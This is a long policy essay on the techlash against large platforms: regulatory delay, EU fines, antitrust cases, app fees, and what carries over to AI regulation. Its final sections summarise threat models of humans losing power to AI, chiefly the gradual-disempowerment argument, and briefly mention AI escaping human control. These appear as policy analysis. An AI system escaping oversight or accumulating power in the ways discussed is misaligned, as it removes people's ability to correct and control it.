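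Instagram fits Collingridge's description well. In 2012 the FTC could have blocked Facebook's purchase of the app fairly easily, but Instagram was small and its future uncertain. By 2020 its importance was obvious, and separating it from Facebook would have been far harder.

The pacing problem explains less about why officials waited. The government sued Google under a law from 1890, and the FTC already had the authority to challenge the Instagram deal when it voted to let it through. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has long argued that new technology requires new law only in particular situations, and that old rules often cover it. State laws against deceiving consumers, for example, covered Meta's claims about children's safety without mentioning social media. The idea of a pacing problem can also make delay look as if no one caused it. Cioffi and colleagues argue that platforms use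 their speed and power to "outpace and thwart" governments, which makes some of the lag a result of strategy.

A faster response is not always better. A detailed rule written in 2012 for feeds of friends' posts would now cover a product that hardly exists. Waiting can bring better evidence, but it helps only if someone collects that evidence and the company does not become much harder to restrain in the meantime.

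### Sixty years of industrial reform

The historian Jennifer Burns, writing for the Niskanen Center, estimates that Americans took roughly 60 years to tame industrial capitalism, from the completion of the transcontinental railroad in 1869 to the end of the 1930s, when the New Deal wrote workplace protections into federal law. Dagan adds that it took so long partly because people had to invent new ways of organizing. The Knights of Labor grew spectacularly and then gave way to unions of skilled workers. Other unions learned to represent everyone in an industry only decades later.

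Burns's estimate is less precise than it sounds. Her dates are about 70 years apart, but elsewhere in the essay she writes of "nearly half a century". Congress began to regulate railroads 18 years after her starting point (1887) and passed the Sherman Act after 21 years (1890). The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil after 42 years (1911), and a federal minimum wage followed after 69 (1938). Any of these could count as the response. A single country's experience, which also included a world war and a depression, can't establish how long such reforms normally take. Burns suggests that the response could come faster this time.

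Her comparison is still a useful warning against judging the techlash too early. If Facebook's opening in 2004 is matched to the start of the railroad, 2026 corresponds to 1891. But the courts sometimes moved faster then. The government sued Standard Oil in November 1906 and won the company's breakup in the Supreme Court in May 1911, 54 months later, while the Google search case has lasted 74 months without a ruling on appeal. A 1903 law had let the government take major antitrust cases straight from the trial court to the Supreme Court, a shortcut Congress restricted in 1974.

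## How much platform power changed

Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than doubled its revenue while the government's search case against Google went through the courts. The other large platforms also grew quickly. The table gives figures for 2016, 2020 and the latest full year, with year-end market values for 2016, 2020 and 2025.

| Company | Revenue, $ billion | Net income, $ billion | Market value, $ trillion |
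|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 90 / 183 / 403 | 19 / 40 / 132 | 0.5 / 1.2 / 3.8 |
| Amazon | 136 / 386 / 717 | 2 / 21 / 78 | 0.4 / 1.6 / 2.5 |
| Apple | 216 / 275 / 479 | 46 / 57 / 132 | 0.6 / 2.3 / 4.0 |
| Meta | 28 / 86 / 201 | 10 / 29 / 60 | 0.3 / 0.8 / 1.7 |
| Microsoft | 85 / 143 / 332 | 17 / 44 / 134 | 0.5 / 1.7 / 3.6 |

The latest revenue and profit figures come from results published by Alphabet (2026), Apple (2026) and Microsoft (2026), from Publishers Weekly's *Amazon Posts Record Results*, and for Meta from Kaohoon International's *Meta Surges on Strong Q4 Results and Upbeat 2026 Outlook*. They cover 2025, except for Apple's, which cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, and Microsoft's, which cover the one that ended in June 2026. The market values are approximate.

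Since 2016 the five companies' combined revenue has almost quadrupled and their profit has risen more than fivefold, while American consumer prices rose by about a third. By the end of 2025 their combined market value had risen nearly sevenfold, while the S&P 500 index of large American companies had roughly tripled.

Profit is the least reliable of these measures. Alphabet's profit for 2025 includes about $25 billion in gains on its holdings in other companies, and Microsoft's includes about $5 billion from its stake in OpenAI. A one-time tax charge cut Meta's profit by around $15 billion. Market value depends on investors' expectations, which lately include high hopes for artificial intelligence.

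Market shares and user numbers come closer to measuring power. The analytics company StatCounter estimates search shares from the visits each search engine sends to a large sample of websites. The research company eMarketer estimates shares of American digital advertising spending, and Meta counts its own users.

| Measure | Around 2016 | 2020 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's share of search worldwide | 92% | 92% | 90% (2025) |
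| Google's and Meta's share of US digital advertising | 55% (2017) | 54% | 48% (2022) |
| Monthly users of Facebook | 1.86 billion | 2.80 billion | 3.07 billion (2023) |
| Daily users of at least one Meta app | Not published | 2.60 billion | 3.58 billion (2025) |

StatCounter doesn't count questions people ask chatbots or searches that end without a click, so Google's share of all the questions people ask has probably fallen by more than two points. The advertising estimates come from different years' reports, and eMarketer sometimes revises them. Meta stopped publishing a separate user count for Facebook after 2023, which makes it harder to tell whether people are leaving Facebook for Instagram or WhatsApp.

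### Why size is not power

In a 2021 Taipei Times column, Leonid Bershidsky called "techlash" an empty word as far as markets and users were concerned. Facebook had averaged 255 days of negative news a year from 2018 to 2020, yet its market value had doubled since the start of 2018, while the S&P 500's had risen by 69%. He argued that if users really thought the companies were evil, they would abandon them in large numbers.

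He was right about investors, who did not expect new rules to ruin the business. The argument about users is weaker, because many of the students who would have paid to rid their campus of TikTok kept using it. Rising revenue is also a poor measure of the terms a company can impose. Much of the recent growth came from renting out computing capacity, which gives a company no power over a hotel that wants to appear in search results. Google's cloud revenue rose by 48% in the last quarter of 2025, and Microsoft's Azure revenue passed $100 billion in a year.

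*Platform Regulation*, the introduction to a special issue of *Academy of Management Perspectives*, argues that dominance depends as much on who relies on whom and who sets technical standards as on market share. One study in the issue follows the video game industry from 1990. The strongest bargaining position passed from console makers to distributors, back to console makers, and then to the companies that make programming tools. Console makers' sales alone would not have shown these shifts.

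Better measures of platform power would be how much of each sale a seller pays the platform, how much business the seller would lose by leaving, and how often the platform has to withdraw terms it wanted. Nobody publishes these regularly. Most evidence about them comes from lawsuits, so it is best for the companies and years those lawsuits covered.

### When a fine changes conduct

The €890 million that Google owes under the DMA is small relative to Alphabet's earnings. Alphabet's 2025 revenue was €356.5 billion, according to the European Commission's decision on search, as reported in PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*. The fine is 0.25% of that, or about 22 hours of revenue. At the same exchange rate, Alphabet's net income was about €117 billion, or €320 million a day, so the fine equals less than three days of profit. By comparison, the $5 billion that Facebook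 paid the FTC in 2020 equaled about 78 days of its 2019 profit before the penalty.

A small fine can still deter if the company gained little from the conduct. The Commission found that Google had broken the rules for about 28 months, so the €890 million fine comes to €32 million a month, a third of 1% of Alphabet's monthly profit. If favoring its own services and restricting app developers earned Google more than €32 million a month in Europe, breaking the rules was profitable even after the fine. If Google had expected only an even chance of a fine, a gain of more than €16 million a month would have made the risk worthwhile. No one outside the company knows how much it gained, and the Commission did not have to estimate it.

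Google's behavior suggests that the prospect of a fine did not worry it much. It described its changes in a compliance report in March 2024 and told the Commission in 2025 and again in 2026 that they were sufficient. It held that position through ten meetings and four formal requests for information. It began preparing tests of new layouts only in February 2026, when a fine was close.

If Google does not comply with the order to stop, it could face daily penalties of up to about €49 million, or 5% of its average daily revenue. At that rate, the penalties would exceed the original fine after 19 days, and they would keep growing until the conduct stopped. The Commission would have to take a further decision to impose them, and it might choose a lower rate. Foo reported for Reuters in *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine* that Google was likely to avoid further fines because regulators saw good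 progress.

An order works best when it is specific and outsiders can check it, as with France's demand for a button to refuse cookies. The search decision is looser because Google chooses how to comply. It may either give rival services the same prominence as its own or take that prominence away from its own. Rivals would prefer equal prominence, but when Google warns that Europeans will lose useful features, it is describing the other option.

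Fines can matter more than their size suggests when they lead to larger fines later or to lawsuits by rivals. The Commission took into account that this was one of its first decisions under the DMA, so a repeat offense should bring a larger fine. A public finding against a platform also helps rivals sue it. A Stockholm court has ordered Google to pay Klarna Technologies about £950 million over comparison shopping, more than both DMA fines combined.

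Older competition fines had no visible effect on Alphabet's growth. Alphabet booked a $5.1 billion fine in 2018 and $2.3 billion for another fine and a settlement in 2019, but its operating income rose from $27.5 billion in 2018 to $41.2 billion in 2020.

### Law or competition

The most costly restriction on Meta's business so far came from Apple. In April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Most users refused. Meta then had more trouble telling whether someone who saw an advertisement on Facebook went on to buy the product, which made its advertisements harder to target and measure.

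In February 2022 Meta estimated that Apple's change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year, equal to more than 8% of its 2021 revenue. That was twice the FTC's penalty, and it would recur. Meta may have had a reason to estimate high, because it had campaigned against the change. Its shares fell by 26% the next day, which wiped out more than $230 billion of market value. They fell partly for other reasons, since Meta had just reported the first drop in Facebook's daily users and was spending heavily on virtual reality.

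Meta's revenue fell by 1% in 2022, its first annual decline, but by 2025 it was 70% higher than in 2021. The company had rebuilt its advertising system to rely more on its own data and on AI predictions. Apple had therefore changed Meta's conduct but weakened the company for only a year or two.

Apple's tracking prompts seem a poor example of society protecting itself. Public concern about privacy made them attractive to Apple, but Apple could impose them only because it controls the iPhone, and it answered to no voters. The prompts shifted power from one company to another, and a regulator then had to restrain Apple. France's competition authority fined it €150 million in March 2025 because the prompts burdened other companies' apps more than Apple's own.

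Law had even less to do with TikTok's rise. The company told an American court that it had about 55 million monthly users worldwide in January 2018 and 689 million in July 2020. It announced a billion in September 2021, before either of the EU's two platform laws applied. Meta responded with Reels, its own feed of short videos, which had annualized revenue of more than $50 billion by late 2025.

Chatbots are a newer test. In May 2025, Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that searches in the Safari browser had fallen the month before for the first time in more than 20 years, which he attributed to AI. Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% that day. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. By October 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

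Google's search business nevertheless grew faster. Revenue from search and related services was 17% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. That quarterly increase of $9 billion was almost nine times the DMA fine. Google had put AI answers into its search results, and its chatbot, Gemini, had more than 750 million monthly users.

Revenue from advertisements that Google places on other companies' websites fell by 1.6% in the same quarter. PPC Land's *Alphabet advertising revenues climb 14% as Gemini app reaches 750 million users* (2026) links this weakness to AI features that keep people on Google's own pages. Chatbots may thus have reduced Google's power over users, who have more places to ask questions, while increasing its power over publishers, who get fewer visitors from Google and can hardly do without the rest.

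Comparing regions is one rough way to separate the effect of law from that of rivals, since chatbots and TikTok are available almost everywhere but the DMA applies only in Europe. In the last quarter of 2025, Alphabet's revenue grew by 12% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 17% in the United States and 23% in Asia and the Pacific, excluding currency changes. European rules could have reduced Google's revenue growth in the first region, but a weaker European economy would explain the gap equally well. Apple's revenue shows no such gap. Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026) puts its European revenue for the quarter ending in September 2026 at $32.0 billion, about 11.5% more than a year earlier and almost the same as its worldwide growth rate.

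The clearest evidence that law changed market position is still the growth of small browsers where Europe required choice screens. Elsewhere, competition from rivals explains the larger shifts. For example, Amazon took much of the share of American advertising that Google and Meta lost, and its advertising revenue rose from about $20 billion in 2020 to $56 billion in 2024. This made the advertising market more competitive, but large platforms still dominated it.

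Law and competition also affect each other. An order to share search data would do little if no company had a product good enough to use it, but several companies now have chatbots that might be good enough. If one of these companies takes a tenth of Google's searches by 2030, it will be hard to tell how much the shared data contributed.

### Mergers that did not happen

The companies' totals don't show whether regulators stopped a platform from buying its next serious rival, because no company's accounts record that a rival stayed independent because of merger control. Some failed deals are public. Britain's competition authority made Meta sell Giphy, a library of animated images. Meta, which had reportedly paid $400 million for Giphy, sold it for $53 million in 2023. In January 2024 Amazon gave up its purchase of iRobot, which makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, because it saw no way to win the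 European Commission's approval.

The iRobot case also shows the harm a mistake can do. The company cut almost a third of its staff on the day the deal collapsed, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, with its Chinese manufacturer set to take it over. Regulators had feared that Amazon would demote rival vacuum cleaners in its store. Blocking the deal prevented that but did not preserve iRobot as an independent American competitor.

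Deals that companies never proposed are harder to count. Alphabet spent $1.6 billion on acquisitions in 2025, down from $2.9 billion the year before and far less than the $91 billion it spent on data centers and other equipment. It may have feared regulators, or it may have thought that computing capacity was a better use of the money. Any such fear did not stop Google from agreeing in March 2025 to pay $32 billion for the security company Wiz, its largest purchase ever, and the Justice Department allowed the deal. Microsoft also completed its $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in 2023 despite the FTC's opposition.

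Companies have also found substitutes for mergers. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology, without buying the company. Britain's competition authority decided that the deal still counted as a merger, then cleared it.

Economists disagree about whether fewer acquisitions help. *Platform Regulation* describes the fear of "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a young one to remove a future threat, and of "kill zones", where investors stop funding anything close to a dominant platform's business. But some founders and investors take risks because they hope to sell to Google or Meta, and an acquirer can sometimes bring a good idea to far more people. The best-known study of killer acquisitions is about drug companies, where it is much easier than with platforms to see that the buyer stopped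 developing a product. Scrutiny seems to have made it slower and riskier for platforms to buy direct rivals, but the benefit to competition is unproven.

### Fees, rights and compliance staff

Lower app fees matter a good deal to the developers who get them. Google's latest cut in its standard commission leaves them with about 14% more from each in-app purchase. The first cuts were narrower. In November 2020, three months after Epic sued, Apple halved its commission for developers with sales of up to $1 million a year. The research company Sensor Tower estimated that the cut covered about 98% of developers but only 5% of the App Store's revenue.

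Apple's accounts show no obvious damage. Its services revenue, which includes app commissions, reached a record $31.6 billion in the quarter ending in September 2026, more than double the figure for the same quarter of 2020. That revenue also includes music, cloud storage and Google's payments to be the default search engine, so commissions could have fallen while the total grew.

New rights for users also do not show up in the totals. A person who refuses to let Meta combine their data still counts as a daily user. Refusal presumably lowers what advertisers will pay to reach that person, but the companies do not publish the difference.

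Rules created jobs inside the companies for people whose task is to object. Meta said in January 2025 that it had spent more than $8 billion on its privacy program since 2019 and that over 3,000 people worked on it. Such staff can stop or change a feature before anyone outside hears of it, so their successes leave little public trace. Their position is also fragile. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of new features for privacy and other risks, though Meta said people would still handle new and complex issues. Staff numbers therefore measure effort, and only internal records could show how often reviewers overruled product managers.

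### Does this amount to real change?

Someone who thinks platform power has declined can argue that power is the ability to act without asking permission, and that the companies now have to ask much more often. In 2012 Facebook could buy Instagram with little trouble, and Apple alone decided what iPhone users could install. Today a platform in Europe has to assess risks before it launches some features, let rivals into parts of its system, and explain itself to officials who can demand documents. Apple withholds products in Europe because of these rules, which it would have little reason to do if they had no effect. On this view, high profits don't show that the platforms have kept their power, since electricity companies can be very profitable under price controls without setting their own prices. Some of the most important orders, such as the one on search data, take effect only in 2027.

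The opposite case is that the platforms have kept most of their power to set terms, because they write the first draft of every new arrangement and then negotiate over the details for years. BEUC described how companies resisted most where their main income was at stake. The choice screens, download tools and advertising archives they conceded cost them little. Google told regulators for two years that it had nothing more to change. Users of the largest services have mostly stayed, sellers on Amazon still pay its fees, and Google still answers about nine in ten searches. Several concessions also depended on current politics, as Meta showed when it dropped its American fact-checkers.

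The second case is stronger on market position, which a decade of law has changed very little, but it is too dismissive of changes in conduct. A developer who pays a lower commission and a user who can refuse tracking are better off even if Alphabet's profits double again. The two sides disagree about who sets the terms partly because they are describing different areas. Courts and regulators now have a real say over app payments and consent to tracking, but much less over fees on Amazon or the ranking of posts and videos.

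In the table below, "documented" means there is good evidence of a change, even a small one. "Disputed" means the evidence or its meaning is contested. "Unknown" means it is too early to tell or nobody has measured the effect.

| Strand | Conduct | Market position | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | Documented: consent requests and access to data | Disputed: small vendors lost ground for a time | Disputed: regulators overruled Meta, but "pay or consent" is unsettled |
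| European competition cases | Documented: Google opened its shopping box to rivals | Disputed: many services take part, but few threaten Google | Disputed: Google designed the remedy |
| Digital Markets Act | Documented: choice screens and rival app stores | Documented for small browsers, unknown elsewhere | Disputed: binding orders, but slow compliance |
| American antitrust cases | Documented: lower app fees and outside payment links | Unknown: remedies are new and appeals continue | Documented for app payments, disputed for search and advertising |
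| Merger control | Documented: some deals abandoned | Disputed: rivals may survive or fail | Unknown |
| Digital Services Act | Documented: TikTok Lite's rewards and its advertising archive | Unknown | Unknown: the cases on feeds are undecided |
| Children's safety | Documented: accounts removed in Australia | Unknown | Disputed: Meta accepted limits, but they depend on knowing users' ages |

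## What carries over to artificial intelligence

Several companies that kept their market positions through the techlash are now among the main builders of artificial intelligence, so some writers have asked whether governments can do better the second time.

### What the comparisons claim

The most direct comparison comes from *AI and the Evolution of Social Media*, a March 2024 essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. They name five traits that made social media harmful and expect AI to share them: advertising, surveillance, the rapid spread of falsehoods, lock-in and monopoly. For example, people have learned to scroll past ads in search results, but they may not be able to tell whether a chatbot recommends a toaster because it is good or because the manufacturer paid. Schneier and Sanders thought it was not too late to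 act and that antitrust law gave the government its greatest leverage. That advice looks optimistic now, because the search case against Google took 59 months to produce remedies.

Sanders and Schneier (2025) make more specific proposals in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*. They want Congress to protect the personal details that people give to AI assistants and to let people move them to a rival assistant. They also suggest that states tax AI companies to pay for job training, schools and health services, much as Maryland taxes digital advertising.

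*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) compares the two technologies feature by feature. Both adapt to each user, and in both, companies use methods that outsiders can't inspect to decide what people may see. But a chatbot talks to one person rather than connecting many, and people use it for many tasks, from arithmetic to programming. Appel recommends giving outside researchers access, asking the public what the rules should be, hiring specialists in children's welfare and elections, and learning about countries other than the United States. She writes about content moderation, so her lessons apply to what a chatbot tells a teenager but hardly to lost jobs or to an AI system that escapes human control.

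Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicts that AI will follow the path of cars and television, whose promoters promised great benefits before problems accumulated and the public demanded rules. It cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of American adults had concerns about AI, and notes that the parties differ less on technology than on most issues. Its prediction of a backlash has held up well, but it is still unclear whether regulation will follow.

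### How far the analogy holds

People took up AI much faster than social media. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users 35 months after its launch in November 2022. Facebook took 91 months to reach 800 million monthly users, a looser measure. ChatGPT grew faster partly because far more people had phones and internet access by 2022. Still, if a response to AI takes as long as the techlash did, it will come when many more people already rely on the technology.

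Some of AI's dangers are also easier to see. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) traces the public alarm of September 2026 to two events. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The other was the public resignation of a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha thinks such talk distracts from more ordinary problems and counts about one wave of it a year since 2023.

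The ordinary problems can be harder to see with chatbots than they were on social media. Researchers could collect public posts, but chatbots answer each person in private. Appel adds that users usually notice when a platform removes a post, while a company can train a chatbot to avoid a subject without anyone learning what the chatbot leaves out.

People harmed by AI may also have less say. Amazon's sellers and Instagram's teenagers used the services they complained about, but AI can hurt people who never chose to use it, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals hack with its help, or an illustrator whose clients switch to generated pictures. A worker who loses a job to a lawful product usually has no one to sue, whereas Kaley could sue over the apps she had used as a child.

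Individual users can probably leave a chatbot more easily than they could leave Facebook, because a chatbot is useful whether or not their friends use it, and several companies offer good ones. An assistant that has learned a person's habits over years would be harder to leave, which is why Sanders and Schneier want people to be able to take that information with them.

Governments could become more dependent on AI companies than they were on social networks. No ministry needed Instagram to pay pensions, but a ministry that reorganizes its work around a company's AI may find it hard to confront that company. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) observes that the leading AI companies also increasingly control the technical decisions, infrastructure and expertise that effective oversight depends on.

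Rivalry with China gives the companies a better argument against regulation than they had before. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg brought notes to a congressional hearing with the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. This carried little weight because a social network has little military use. But AI has many military uses, and Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "wins". The rivalry does not rule out regulation, however. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and fear of China moved Congress to pass the TikTok law in seven weeks.

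The two industries also have many of the same owners. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, much of it for AI. Together that is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic are newer companies, but Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. AI could weaken the old platforms, as the judge in the search case hoped when he ordered Google to share data with rivals, or give them a second source of power.

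### The case that the response is faster

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. When chatbots became popular, legislators added duties for the general-purpose models behind them. Appel doubts that the EU could have done this so quickly if it had not already been working on AI. Privacy scandals similarly helped laws most when someone had already drafted them.

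The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's launch. Facebook was 14 years old when the GDPR took effect. The EU has since applied the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act to ChatGPT.

American politicians also worried about AI early. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI argued for licensing the most powerful models and governments met for a summit on AI safety. In September 2025, California required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The federal government spent months trying to override such state laws. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the federal government's attitude changed remarkably after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyberattack and defense.

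*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals on the most advanced models that members of Congress had put forward by December 4, 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous model |
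| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organizations | Companies would need approval before a release |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organizations | The government could block a dangerous model |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, and it would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders. Congress has never come close to giving an official such power over a social network.

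The proposals also differ from earlier ones in how they treat state laws. In May 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 plan by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Disagreement over whether federal law should do so has helped block a federal privacy law for years.

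### The case that it is not

None of the three proposals is law, and one is only a discussion draft. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not have to comply with most of it until the middle of 2028.

The history of children's safety bills is a reason not to count proposals as progress. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3, but it did not become law. By mid-September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol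 Hill*). At the end of 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed one enacted law, the act against posting intimate images without consent, which also covers images made with AI.

The White House has acted without Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that it gave the leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, and they write that Schiff's bill would in effect formalize how the administration already handles new models. This is faster than passing a law, but a president can drop such demands as easily as he makes them. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked the Senate for binding standards in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The signatories argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to set their own safety rules. They welcomed the companies' recent promises of openness but noted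 that these are voluntary and cover only what the companies allow.

The EU has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, which were due to start in August 2026. The Commission had proposed a delay of up to 16 months, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. If the duties start in December 2027, that will be 80 months after the law was proposed, compared with 76 months for the GDPR, so the EU's early start on AI would have saved no time on this part of the law.

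The companies' support for regulation has also been unreliable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for rules in 2023 and told it in May 2025 that none were needed. Chesterman describes a wider habit of accepting regulation in theory while opposing every specific proposal.

AI companies and investors now also spend heavily on elections. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support light regulation. That sum is more than eight large technology companies together spent on federal lobbying in 2025. But Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want stricter rules. Hashim and colleagues expect spending on the 2028 elections to far exceed that on the 2026 midterms.

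### Polls and data centers

Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred faster development. In December 2026, Transformer, Hashim and colleagues' publication, released a poll which found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

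Public demand for rules on AI therefore looks stronger than it ever was for the platforms. Pew found that about half of Americans wanted more regulation of them. The survey questions differ, however, and people who say they want rules may still vote on other issues.

Opposition to data centers has had more immediate effects. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, estimated that local opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the next three months. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project that Amazon was expected to use. Two months later Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected.

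A data center needs land, power and often water, so a town council can stop one without understanding how a chatbot works. Nobody had that kind of leverage over Facebook's feed. But most residents object to higher electricity bills, noise and water use rather than to the power of AI companies, and a company that loses one site can look for another, as Microsoft did in the same part of Wisconsin. Local opposition can slow the industry's growth and raise its costs, but it gives residents no say in what the models do.

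### The gradual disempowerment argument

Pressure from the techlash worked best where companies or governments needed the people applying it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines what would happen if that need faded.

They argue that people keep economies and governments roughly in line with their interests in two ways. One is deliberate, through votes, strikes, boycotts and purchases. The other is easy to overlook because it has always been present. Institutions cannot function without people's work, taxes and cooperation, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. States extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and can more easily ignore them.

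If AI did most of the work, other countries could become more like oil states. Suppose a government raises $100 in taxes, $80 from workers and $20 from company profits. A general strike puts the $80 at risk. If AI takes over most jobs and the shares reverse, the same strike puts only $20 at risk, and the government has more reason to please the companies that pay the rest. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and nobody set out to take power.

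Kulveit and colleagues expect the obvious remedies to move the problem elsewhere. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that kept people in charge could lose business to competitors that did not, and those competitors could spend their profits on lobbying. The researchers admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

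Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they describe the pressures that make matters worse but leave out resistance. New machines have often provoked organized opposition, from the Luddites who smashed textile machinery in 1811 to the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organize better than earlier groups did.

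The omission is serious, and the techlash is evidence that people push back. But Jedlička's examples also fit the theory he criticizes. The writers won while studios still needed them to make shows. The Luddites' employers could replace them with machines, and their revolt had little lasting effect.

### Which levers AI could weaken

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) lists consumer choice, strikes, damage to reputation and lawsuits as people's main checks on companies. AI would weaken some of these checks more than others.

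Workers have the most leverage to lose from AI. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018 partly because its engineers were expensive to replace, and AI that writes software reduces that expense. A company with fewer employees also has fewer people who might copy internal documents, as Frances Haugen did. The remaining staff could still leak. AI systems may also leave detailed records that a court can demand, but someone has to know the records exist to ask for them.

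News sites were already losing visitors as Google answered more questions on its own pages. Convincing AI-generated fakes could also make it easier for a company to dismiss a genuine leak. But reporters can use AI to search a large set of documents in hours instead of months.

Voters keep their votes even if they lose their jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that elections could continue while deciding less, because politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. That is still mostly a prediction, and for now campaign money is a more familiar threat.

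Juries look like the most reliable of these checks in the near term. Because a chatbot composes its own replies, AI companies may find it harder to use Section 230 as a defense than Meta did. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle lawsuits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides. But a jury needs a plaintiff with an identifiable injury, so it can punish a company for a dangerous product but can't compensate a whole population for a slow loss of bargaining power.

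Rival companies changed Meta's business more than most laws did, and AI makes it cheaper for a small team to build a competing service. But many such teams rent their computing capacity from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. More competition might also protect people who use AI without helping workers. It could even hasten what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because a company under pressure from rivals has more reason to replace its staff.

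### Whether there is time

How soon any of this matters depends on how fast organizations hand work and decisions to AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but people and organizations to change much more slowly. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless someone reforms them. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers by AI agents.

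Kapoor and Narayanan first set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), comparing AI with electricity and the internet. If they are right, workers and voters will keep their leverage for a long time, and even a response that takes five years may come soon enough. ChatGPT's rapid growth does not refute them, because asking a chatbot for advice is a much smaller step than letting it run a department.

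Kapoor and colleagues regard existing institutions as a source of stability, but they do not conclude that governments can wait. They think these institutions need serious reform, and that societies should prepare to withstand AI's harms rather than rely mainly on making the models safe.

Slow change would not refute Kulveit and colleagues either, since their argument is about the direction of change more than its speed. A slow loss of influence could be harder to resist, because scandals such as Cambridge Analytica and Haugen's documents gave much of the techlash its force, and a gradual decline in people's bargaining power may never produce one. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments and researchers to measure the decline by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much of national income goes to workers. By their figures, workers' share has stayed near 60%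 in the United States for over a century. A steady fall would warn people while employers and governments still needed them, when they could still act on it.
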